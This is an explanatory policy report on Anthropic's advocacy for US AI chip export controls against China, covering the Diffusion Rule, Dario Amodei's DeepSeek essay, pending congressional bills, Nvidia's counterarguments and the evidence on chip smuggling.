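# Anthropic's advocacy for chip export controls, compared with its requests for AI safety rules

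## US chip export controls and what Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude. Since January 2025, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have pressed the US government to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, has openly opposed this effort. Critics concerned with AI safety, by contrast, think Anthropic asks forcefully for rules that hold back Chinese competitors but only lightly for safety rules that would bind Anthropic itself. Most of the company's requests on chips concern particular clauses of US export law, so understanding them requires some knowledge of how that law works.

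### Chips, compute and licenses

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve, and almost all of that work is simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel. An AI chip handles many thousands of these operations at once, compared with a few for a laptop's central processor, and fast links between chips let tens of thousands of them work on a single model. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has become the usual unit for measuring AI computing power. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the Blackwell chips are a generation newer. The H20 is a weaker variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to sell legally in China.

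Compute is the total processing power available to train and run AI models. It matters because a model's performance improves fairly predictably as its developer increases the model's size, the data it trains on and the compute used for training, an observed pattern known as the "scaling laws". Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Senate testimony by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business who in May 2025 named limited computing resources as the most severe problem. Allen thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that without US controls China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

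US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS sets a technical threshold for AI chips. To sell a chip above the threshold to a listed country, a company must apply for a license, which BIS can refuse. The US also claims authority over chips that never enter the country, such as those a factory in Taiwan makes and ships directly to a buyer elsewhere, because nearly every advanced chip factory relies on American tools or software.

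### The rules since 2022

BIS first restricted AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the speed of its link to other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower links and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the link test, which restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

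In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a reasoning model called R1 that came close to the best American systems, and many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. In written answers to a House committee, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that DeepSeek reported training R1's underlying model on H800s, which it had probably obtained in the year before the 2023 rule took effect.

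In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing beyond China to most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) summarizes them as few restrictions for close allies, some limits for most other countries, and strict controls for adversaries. The middle tier's limits included caps on the number of chips. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy) of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

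In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened one control by requiring a license to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped those sales. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The older controls on China stayed in place.

Sales to China then reopened in stages. The administration allowed the H20 again in July 2025 and cleared the much stronger H200 in December, according to *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee testimony of David Feith of the Hudson Institute. The H200 decision, made on December 8, required a payment of 25% on the sales, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). Licenses followed in May 2026 but brought little business. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data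 center revenue in the second quarter of the year, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

The newest rule covers chips that stay outside China. A Chinese company can rent time on a data center in another country and train a model there over the internet. Since November 19, 2026, the rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

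### Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule

Anthropic's fullest statement of what it wanted is the comment it filed with the Commerce Department on April 29, 2025, two weeks before the rescission. Parts of it repeat a March 6 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. In that submission, Anthropic urged the government to restrict the H20, and by late April the government had done so. Anthropic applauded the restriction in its April comment, then discussed the Diffusion Rule.

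Anthropic's main request was to keep and strengthen the rule. It expected what it calls powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. It wrote that the first nation to have them would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so controls would do the most good right away. Amodei had made the case at length in an essay that January.

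If the administration wanted to change the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic asked it to keep the rule in force and the deadlines fixed while it made the changes. Chinese firms had bought about a million H20s in 2024, for $12 billion, and ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the US required a license to export them. Anthropic expected any pause in the rule to set off a similar rush to stockpile chips, this time through third countries.

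Anthropic also wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centers and sound controls of their own move up a tier, or receive more chips, after signing an agreement with the US government. It proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign such an agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. These countries would have to align their export rules with those of the US, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic made this proposal on remote access about a year and a half before BIS wrote a rule on it.

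Anthropic's most concrete request was to lower the no-license threshold. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to about 1,700 H100s without review, and the order did not count against the country's cap. Anthropic valued an order of that size at about $40 million and warned that smugglers could place many orders just under the limit. It did not propose a specific threshold, and suggested leaving the number to the four members of the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that decides which foreign buyers to restrict.

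Anthropic did not say how many chips could slip through this way. The following arithmetic is this report's own:

| Chips wanted | Orders of 1,700 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 1 | $40 million |
| 50,000 | 30 | $1.2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 590 | $24 billion |

A buyer with enough money could have assembled a cluster of 50,000 chips, the size at which Anthropic wanted a treaty-like agreement, through thirty orders within the allowance, without any official reviewing a form. Smuggling would have been harder than this suggests, because the allowance applied per final recipient and per calendar year. Thirty orders in one year would take thirty front companies, and the 590 orders needed for about a million chips would take an operation that Nvidia's own sales staff could hardly overlook. Halving the allowance would have doubled the number of front companies needed, but the same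 method would still have worked. Legal sales to China were also much larger than smuggling. A million H20s went there legally in 2024, although each was a weaker chip than an H100.

On enforcement, Anthropic asked for more money, analysts and monitoring for BIS, again without giving a figure. It also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", in half a sentence that doesn't specify the weights or the restrictions. The Diffusion Rule already contained a control of this kind, so keeping the rule would have kept the control. Still, this is the only request in the comment that directly concerns Anthropic's own product, and it is the least developed. The summary Anthropic published on its website the next day lists three recommendations, on tiers, the threshold and enforcement funding, but not the one on model weights.

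To support its case for controls, Anthropic cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs have increased their training compute about fivefold each year and Chinese labs about threefold. If those rates hold, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute will grow by about two-thirds each year. The Chinese slowdown is consistent with the controls working, but they cannot explain all of it, because it began in late 2021, before the first chip controls of October 2022. Epoch AI also regards some of its estimates for individual Chinese models as speculative.

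Anthropic also projected that by 2027, training could cost ten times more in countries limited to older, legal chips than in countries with current ones. It says chips double in power every two years. At that pace, a tenfold gap takes six to seven years to open, so the projection depends on China being limited to chips from roughly 2020 or 2021. Clearing the H200, which first shipped in 2024, for sale removed much of that gap on paper, but the chip has found few buyers.

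Besides its points about China, Anthropic argued in the comment that caps on foreign compute would keep data center construction in the United States and in the hands of American firms, and it described American labs as short of chips. Limits on foreign buyers reduce revenue for Nvidia, which sells chips, but Anthropic buys them, so the limits weaken its competitors and may ease the shortage. This does not make the security argument wrong, and Anthropic stated the supply point openly. But its requests to keep the rule, and those on tiers, the threshold and BIS funding, would not have burdened the company much.

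### From a rule to legislation

With the Diffusion Rule gone, Anthropic took its case to Congress. On December 2, 2025, its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the same hearing as Allen (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). According to the Washington Examiner, which obtained his statement in advance (*Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*), he stressed the importance of advanced chips in the competition with China and faulted the Biden administration, in which he had served, for not acting decisively or quickly enough. He testified six days before Trump announced the H200 sales, though later accounts sometimes treat the testimony as a protest against them.

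Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that Amodei visited the Capitol on February 10, 2026, two months after the decision. He met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then, in private, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. Warren told reporters the same day that she would introduce a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China and give Congress some power to block exports. Amodei had access to these lawmakers, but he did not necessarily cause the bill, since members of both parties were already angry about the H200.

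On May 14, 2026, Anthropic published a paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, that widened its request from restricting chips to restricting everything that helps Chinese labs keep up. In one scenario the United States holds a commanding lead by 2028, and in the other China stays level. Anthropic called the existing controls incredibly successful and attributed the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* said the paper's timing was no coincidence. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

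Two months later, at the Aspen Security Forum, Chhabra estimated the US lead at six to nine months on average and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If he is right, distillation has cut the lead by about half, and chip controls alone would not restore it. The estimate comes from Anthropic, whose own models are being copied.

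### Three bills in the defense act

By then Congress had three export-control bills in play, and Anthropic supports all of them.

The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks sponsors in the Senate, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers, which would put into law some of what BIS did by rule in November. A rule is easy to withdraw, as the Diffusion Rule showed, and the bills' supporters give durability as a main reason for legislating.

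Republican senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to tell the government if a chip was diverted or tampered with after a sale. Roll Call reported in September that the bill would require a tracking mechanism on the chips. According to Faisal, the December version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A House committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026.

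The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to the machines that make chips. China cannot easily replace equipment from ASML of the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the bill would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to align their export controls with those of the US. If they did not, the US would apply its own controls to the foreign companies. An early version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but after negotiations the bill would let them do so with US permission. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's expected revenue this year, and the Dutch government has objected to the bill.

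In July 2026, senators added all three bills to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026; Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century. A similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

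On September 3 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked Congress to take the bills out again. It argued that they would damage America's position in world markets, and that even the impression of growing government control over American technology makes foreign customers stop trusting the products. It called the 18 months in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". Anthropic, until then a member, resigned. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) first reported the resignation on September 8, and ITI confirmed that its stance on the three bills was the reason. Losing the membership matters little to a company of Anthropic's size, but AnthropicQ publicly broke over binding legislation with an association that includes Google, one of its largest investors and a supplier of its computing power.

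The defense bill was then on hold for the November elections. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The administration's position is mixed. The White House gave technical help with the text of the three bills, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). His view is hard to reconcile with a congressional veto over chips like the H200, though it does not apply to the ban on Blackwell sales.

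On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's view that the endorsement was significant, and Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills and expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to vote on it before it could go to the president.

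## Amodei's argument for keeping AI chips from China

Amodei made the case for chip controls twice in January 2025. Early in the month he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for stronger controls in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. Then DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's stock fell about 17%, and many commentators asked why the US should restrict chips that a good model apparently didn't need. Amodei answered them on January 29 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Most of the essay is about the economics of training AI models, which its policy conclusion depends on.

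### Why cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips

Amodei starts with the scaling laws, which he helped document at OpenAI in 2020. In his made-up example, each tenfold increase in training cost lets a model solve another 20% of important coding tasks: a $1 million model might solve 20%, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Efficiency gains shift this curve. If a lab learns to train twice as efficiently, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei writes that every leading lab regularly finds gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. Newer chips have the same effect. In 2020 his team put the gain from better algorithms alone at about 1.68x a year. In 2025 he guessed that better algorithms, better hardware and more efficient use of that hardware together gave about 4x a year.

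Occasionally labs also start to scale something new. Until 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Labs had spent so little on this stage that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, and several companies could afford that. Amodei thought this explained R1, which DeepSeek made by adding a cheap second stage to DeepSeek-V3, a strong pretrained model it had released about a month earlier. He expected fewer companies to keep up once spending on the new stage reached hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

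V3 impressed Amodei more, and it was the source of the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Allen explained the figure in testimony to the House Science Committee. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 hours of H800 time, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), this is the rental price of one training run. It leaves out the cluster, the engineers, the data and the work of turning V3 into R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (H100s, H800s and H20s), which Amodei valued at about $1 billion. With 50,000 H800s, the V3 run would take about 56 hours, but labs use most of their chips for experiments and for models they don't release.

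For a fairer comparison, Amodei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. His calculation has two factors:

- A year of ordinary progress makes a model of a given quality up to 4 times cheaper.
- V3 was weaker than the best American models by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of its quality would have needed only half their compute in the first place.

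Multiplied together, these factors mean that a training cost about 8 times lower than that of a year-old American model would be expected. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits the cost Amodei gives for Sonnet. If Sonnet cost only $30 million, V3 was only about 5 times cheaper, and DeepSeek was behind the trend. Amodei hints that this is closer to the truth.

Both factors are his own estimates, and the result depends heavily on them. With the older rate of 1.68x a year, the expected saving would be only 3.4x, and DeepSeek would look well ahead of the trend. Amodei's best support for the higher rate is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That works out to a price drop of more than 6x a year, although prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

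Amodei argues that this trend doesn't lead labs to buy fewer chips because they spend the savings on better models. Suppose a lab with $100 million becomes four times more efficient. It could train last year's model for $25 million, or spend the full $100 million on a model that would have cost $400 million a year ago. In his illustration, the better model raises the share of coding tasks solved from 60% to about 72%. Because that model is also worth more, the lab has a reason to raise its budget. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's stock baffling. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) similarly argues that American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train even stronger models.

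This reasoning works for the most advanced models, but training a model of any fixed ability takes fewer chips each year, in China too. If a system takes a million chips to train in 2027 and that number falls 4x a year, it takes 250,000 in 2028 and about 60,000 in 2029, not far above the fleet DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. The real decline would be slower for China, since some of the 4x comes from newer chips that the controls keep out. But Amodei's own numbers imply that controls can delay a Chinese system of that kind by a few years but can't prevent it. He seems to accept this, since a week later he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible.

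### From chips to a unipolar world

The policy argument of the essay has six premises:

1. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and several American companies will have the chips.
2. China can't make enough competitive chips of its own by then.
3. China can't smuggle in millions of chips either. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder.
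4. Well-enforced export controls therefore determine whether China also has such AI. If it does, the world is "bipolar". If it doesn't, the world is "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the US and its allies have these systems.
5. The unipolar world is better. Even at parity in AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead in everything.
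6. A temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems.

Amodei hedges the final premise, writing that it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last. He also says the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance and that China should share in the benefits of AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, he suggested that American companies could let Chinese researchers use powerful models to develop cancer drugs while blocking requests about weapons.

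Much of the argument depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he called that period almost irrelevant because the balance of power will be at stake in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. In January 2026 he still expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so his forecast has slipped a little. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it to take three to five years, or even ten, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. If ten years is right, the controls will have given Chinese chipmakers years of protected domestic demand before the decisive period begins.

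Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer's rebuttal, accepts that controls may change the pace of AI development but argues that nothing will stop its spread. Amodei could agree with nearly all of that, because his case is about pace. The two sides disagree over whether a year or two matters much more when powerful AI first appears than at other times.

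### Other ways to get compute

Amodei based his low opinion of Chinese chips on Huawei's Ascend series, which he and Pottinger called "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's best. They also noted that no significant cluster of Ascend chips existed outside China, a sign that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If output then doubled every year, Huawei would make about 1.4 million chips from 2025 through 2027. That is more than the essay's "can't get millions" suggests, but the chips would be weaker and shared among all of China's AI companies, at a time when Amodei expects several American companies to have millions each. The premise therefore looks sound as a claim that American companies will have more compute, but shakier as a claim that China will have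 too little.

Legal sales were a larger gap in the export controls in early 2025 than smuggling. The million H20s that went to China in 2024 were roughly 20 times DeepSeek's whole reported fleet. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had only about 10,000 H100s, which Amodei thought someone must have smuggled or routed through a shell company. His point that nobody can smuggle a million chips matters little if Nvidia can sell a million legally, but he did ask for a ban on the H20 in both the essay and the interview.

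How much those million chips helped depends on what they were used for. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, and pretraining is mostly arithmetic, so a million H20s could do the pretraining work of about 150,000 H100s at best. The H20 is better suited to inference, which means running a finished model. The model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Memory speed is therefore often the bottleneck, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's. Amodei said the H20 could not have trained V3 but might have helped with R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many trial answers. As labs put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, the H20's weakness in pretraining matters less.

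Chinese companies can also rent chips. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, raised the case of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, which he described as Oracle's largest customer. Amodei was less worried about rented chips than owned ones, because the US can cut off access to rented chips instantly, while a company that owns chips can keep training new models. But he acknowledged that a company keeps any model it has already trained, and he thought the US would eventually have to stop Chinese companies from renting chips at scale. BIS wrote its rule on remote access almost two years later.

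Distillation is a bigger problem for the argument, because a lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs needs less compute. It doesn't need many examples either. Mowshowitz reported that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning were enough to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, and that one researcher had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview with 17,000. Export controls don't prevent this copying, because it happens through ordinary accounts.

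In the essay, Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. By July 2026, according to Seth, Anthropic's Chhabra was saying that virtually all of China's leading labs were distilling them, and that Anthropic was shutting down millions of accounts a week that facilitated it. To make distillation harder, some labs also hide their models' reasoning.

A Chinese lab could also steal a model's weights. Amodei told ChinaTalk that protecting the best models from state spies for two years would be "quite challenging". He said the thief could run a stolen model without much difficulty, but developing the next one would be much harder.

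Chips still matter. A lab that relies on copying needs a leader to copy, so it can stay close behind more easily than it can get ahead. Running a copied or stolen model also takes chips, so a country short of them could run fewer instances. But distillation and theft undermine Amodei's claim that chip controls are the most important determinant of whether the world is bipolar, since China could have powerful models without getting millions of chips.

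### Whether a lead would last

Amodei's hope for a durable lead rests on AI that speeds up AI research, known as recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill, in his *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this would favor the leader. In his example, if OpenAI trained GPT-6, which trained GPT-7, which trained GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the steps in between. Commenters suggested that a lab could keep its best models to itself or limit how much outsiders can use them. Either approach would reduce the lab's sales and would work only until someone stole the weights.

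A better answer to Whitfill may be that AI systems that do research need compute to run. A country with ten times as much compute can run about ten times as many of them, even if both countries have the same model. Export controls would then matter more after self-improvement begins than before. Amodei doesn't state this argument explicitly in the essay.

AI self-improvement is less speculative now than it was in January 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of its code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

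The military side of the argument also depends on AI improving itself. Anthropic wrote to the Commerce Department that powerful AI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, treats the possibility of such an advantage as a premise that must be argued for separately. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they take a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. Electricity changed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transportation and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a two-year lead would not decide much. Ding allows that AI could be different, especially if it improves itself.

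### Whether the argument calls for a race

Other critics object to how Amodei wants the United States to use its lead. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* notes that the United States is also putting AI to military use, for instance through OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, and asks why the only choices should be American or Chinese dominance. In the essay, Amodei claims only that China could direct more of its resources to military AI, and he offers no evidence for this. His deeper reason is political, and he told ChinaTalk that his view would be completely different if China had liberalized.

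*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Amodei's own warnings to argue against him. It says that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is suicidally reckless, and only international cooperation can make AI safe. Mowshowitz also rejects the race, but he agrees with Amodei about chips and strongly supports export controls. In the week of the essay, he wrote that the biggest danger was a rush to "beat China" in which the US felt unable to do any safety work at all.

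In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei replied that two evenly matched powers will race anyway because each has too much to gain. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and he prefers to rely on holding the rival back as far as possible because it leaves more time for caution. He was skeptical of a deal with China unless someone produced truly compelling evidence that AI threatens everyone, and he told people who want a pause that finding such evidence should be their top priority. In the long run, he wants international governance of AI and hopes the US can negotiate it from a position of strength.

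The essay doesn't call for hurrying toward self-improving AI, but a reader could infer a reason to hurry from its premises. If self-improvement makes a lead permanent, the leader has a strong incentive to start it before losing the lead. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A critic responding to *When AI builds itself* on LessWrong took this to mean that Anthropic would race ahead without knowing how to make such systems safe. That reading is uncharitable, but it points to a real conflict. A country can use a lead to proceed more cautiously or to extend it, and Amodei has given both as reasons for wanting one.

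### The forecasts in late 2026

Executives at American AI companies have estimated how far Chinese models trail at several points since the essay:

| Date | Estimate by | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei, for DeepSeek-V3 | 7–10 months |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, cited by eWeek | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | Chhabra, cited by Seth | 6–9 months on average |

These are rough judgments by competitors of the Chinese labs, and the first concerns a single model. Still, the gap seems to have stayed about the same or narrowed slightly, although Amodei expected export controls to greatly widen the difference in compute with the next generation of clusters. But measuring the gap in months may understate the American lead. If AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic reports, a six-month lag represents more progress in 2026 than in 2025.

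Estimates of compute vary more. In spring 2025, about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers was in the US and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one, though the database covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes ten to one. At either ratio, Chinese labs have stayed closer to US labs in model ability than in computing power. Scaling laws partly explain this, since each step in ability takes a tenfold increase in cost, and distillation probably explains much of the rest.

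The most direct evidence that the controls have an effect comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said access to chips was the limit on what his company could do, in remarks that Mowshowitz dates to November 2024. The Tencent executive whom Allen quoted said much the same six months later. Companies don't usually advertise that they are short of supplies, though both executives may have wanted the controls lifted. But Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the shortage pushed Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently, so the controls may have accelerated China's progress.

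Amodei rejected that explanation because DeepSeek, with perhaps a third to a half as many chips as a major American lab, wasn't much more constrained than its rivals. But if DeepSeek wasn't seriously short of chips, its success doesn't show that the controls failed or that they worked. In the same essay, Amodei argued that they were working because DeepSeek would otherwise have had only top-of-the-line H100s. This is a fair argument that the controls lowered the quality of DeepSeek's chips, but it gives little evidence that they affected the quality of its models.

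Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to Nvidia's best chips, so a steady gap of six to nine months could mean either that the controls kept China from catching up or that they made little difference. Amodei's forecast of a unipolar world also assumed well-enforced controls that kept millions of chips out of China. The US has not consistently had such a policy since he wrote the essay, as it has cleared both the H20 and the H200 for sale there.

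## Nvidia's objections and the evidence on smuggling

Anthropic and Nvidia first clashed in public over smuggling. On April 30, 2025, the day after filing its comment on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic wrote on its website that smugglers evading export controls had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia sells to video gamers and, in far more powerful versions, to AI companies.

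Nvidia replied the next day. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way, and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*).

### What Anthropic's sources describe

Both incidents happened, and customs officers photographed the goods. According to TechSpot, one woman entered China with 202 Intel processors wrapped around her torso under a false belly. In 2023, Hong Kong customs arrested two people with 70 "computer display cards" and 617 pounds of lobsters.

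But neither case shows anyone smuggling AI chips. For the false pregnancy, Anthropic cited a 2022 article whose headline identifies the processors as Intel's Alder Lake line, made for ordinary PCs. The woman was probably avoiding Chinese import duties, not American export controls. The graphics cards may have been more powerful, but 70 of them would matter little to an AI lab. Even Wccftech, the hardware site that Anthropic cited, wrote in *NVIDIA's chips have been smuggled to China through live lobsters* that such incidents mostly involved consumer PC hardware. Nvidia was wrong to call the stories tall tales, but Anthropic shouldn't have offered them as examples of people evading export controls.

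One of the larger cases in Anthropic's comment is also weak evidence. It involved 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, that went to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. That is about $226 a chip. By Anthropic's figures, an H100 cost roughly $23,500, so these can't have been top AI chips. The operation also began more than two years before the US first restricted AI chips in October 2022.

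The comment's strongest evidence was a case in Singapore, where, according to Anthropic, prosecutors alleged that local firms had arranged to move $390 million of servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Anthropic also cited reporting by The Information that several smuggling networks regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. These were allegations and press reports, but they concerned the relevant kind of hardware in quantities large enough to matter to an AI lab. Nvidia did not address them in its statement, and responded instead to Anthropic's example of chips smuggled with live lobsters.

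### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia also has a serious argument against the controls that doesn't depend on smuggling. The principle behind it, as chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, is that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million of them, so a company with a large market has more money to spend on improving its chips. Developers also write their code for one chipmaker's software, which makes switching hard. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, and their money and their programmers' work go into improving Huawei's products. Huawei can then sell those products in other countries.

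Huang told House investigators on December 1 that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to build its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. In May 2025 he had valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry".

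His 5G comparison shows that a Chinese company can come to dominate an important technology worldwide, but export controls didn't cause that. Huawei was already a leader in 5G when the US put it on a trade blacklist in 2019, and by then no American company made comparable network equipment. His point about software is stronger. Anthropic conceded that America's software advantage is "less durable and harder to protect" than its lead in computing power, and controls that push Chinese developers onto Huawei's software could erode that advantage sooner.

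Amodei responded to the argument for spreading American technology abroad at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said this approach may have made sense for older technologies such as telecoms equipment, but that AI could concentrate unprecedented intelligence in data centers that a single state controls (Digital Watch, *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*, 2026). In an interview with Bloomberg (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026), he compared selling H200s to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

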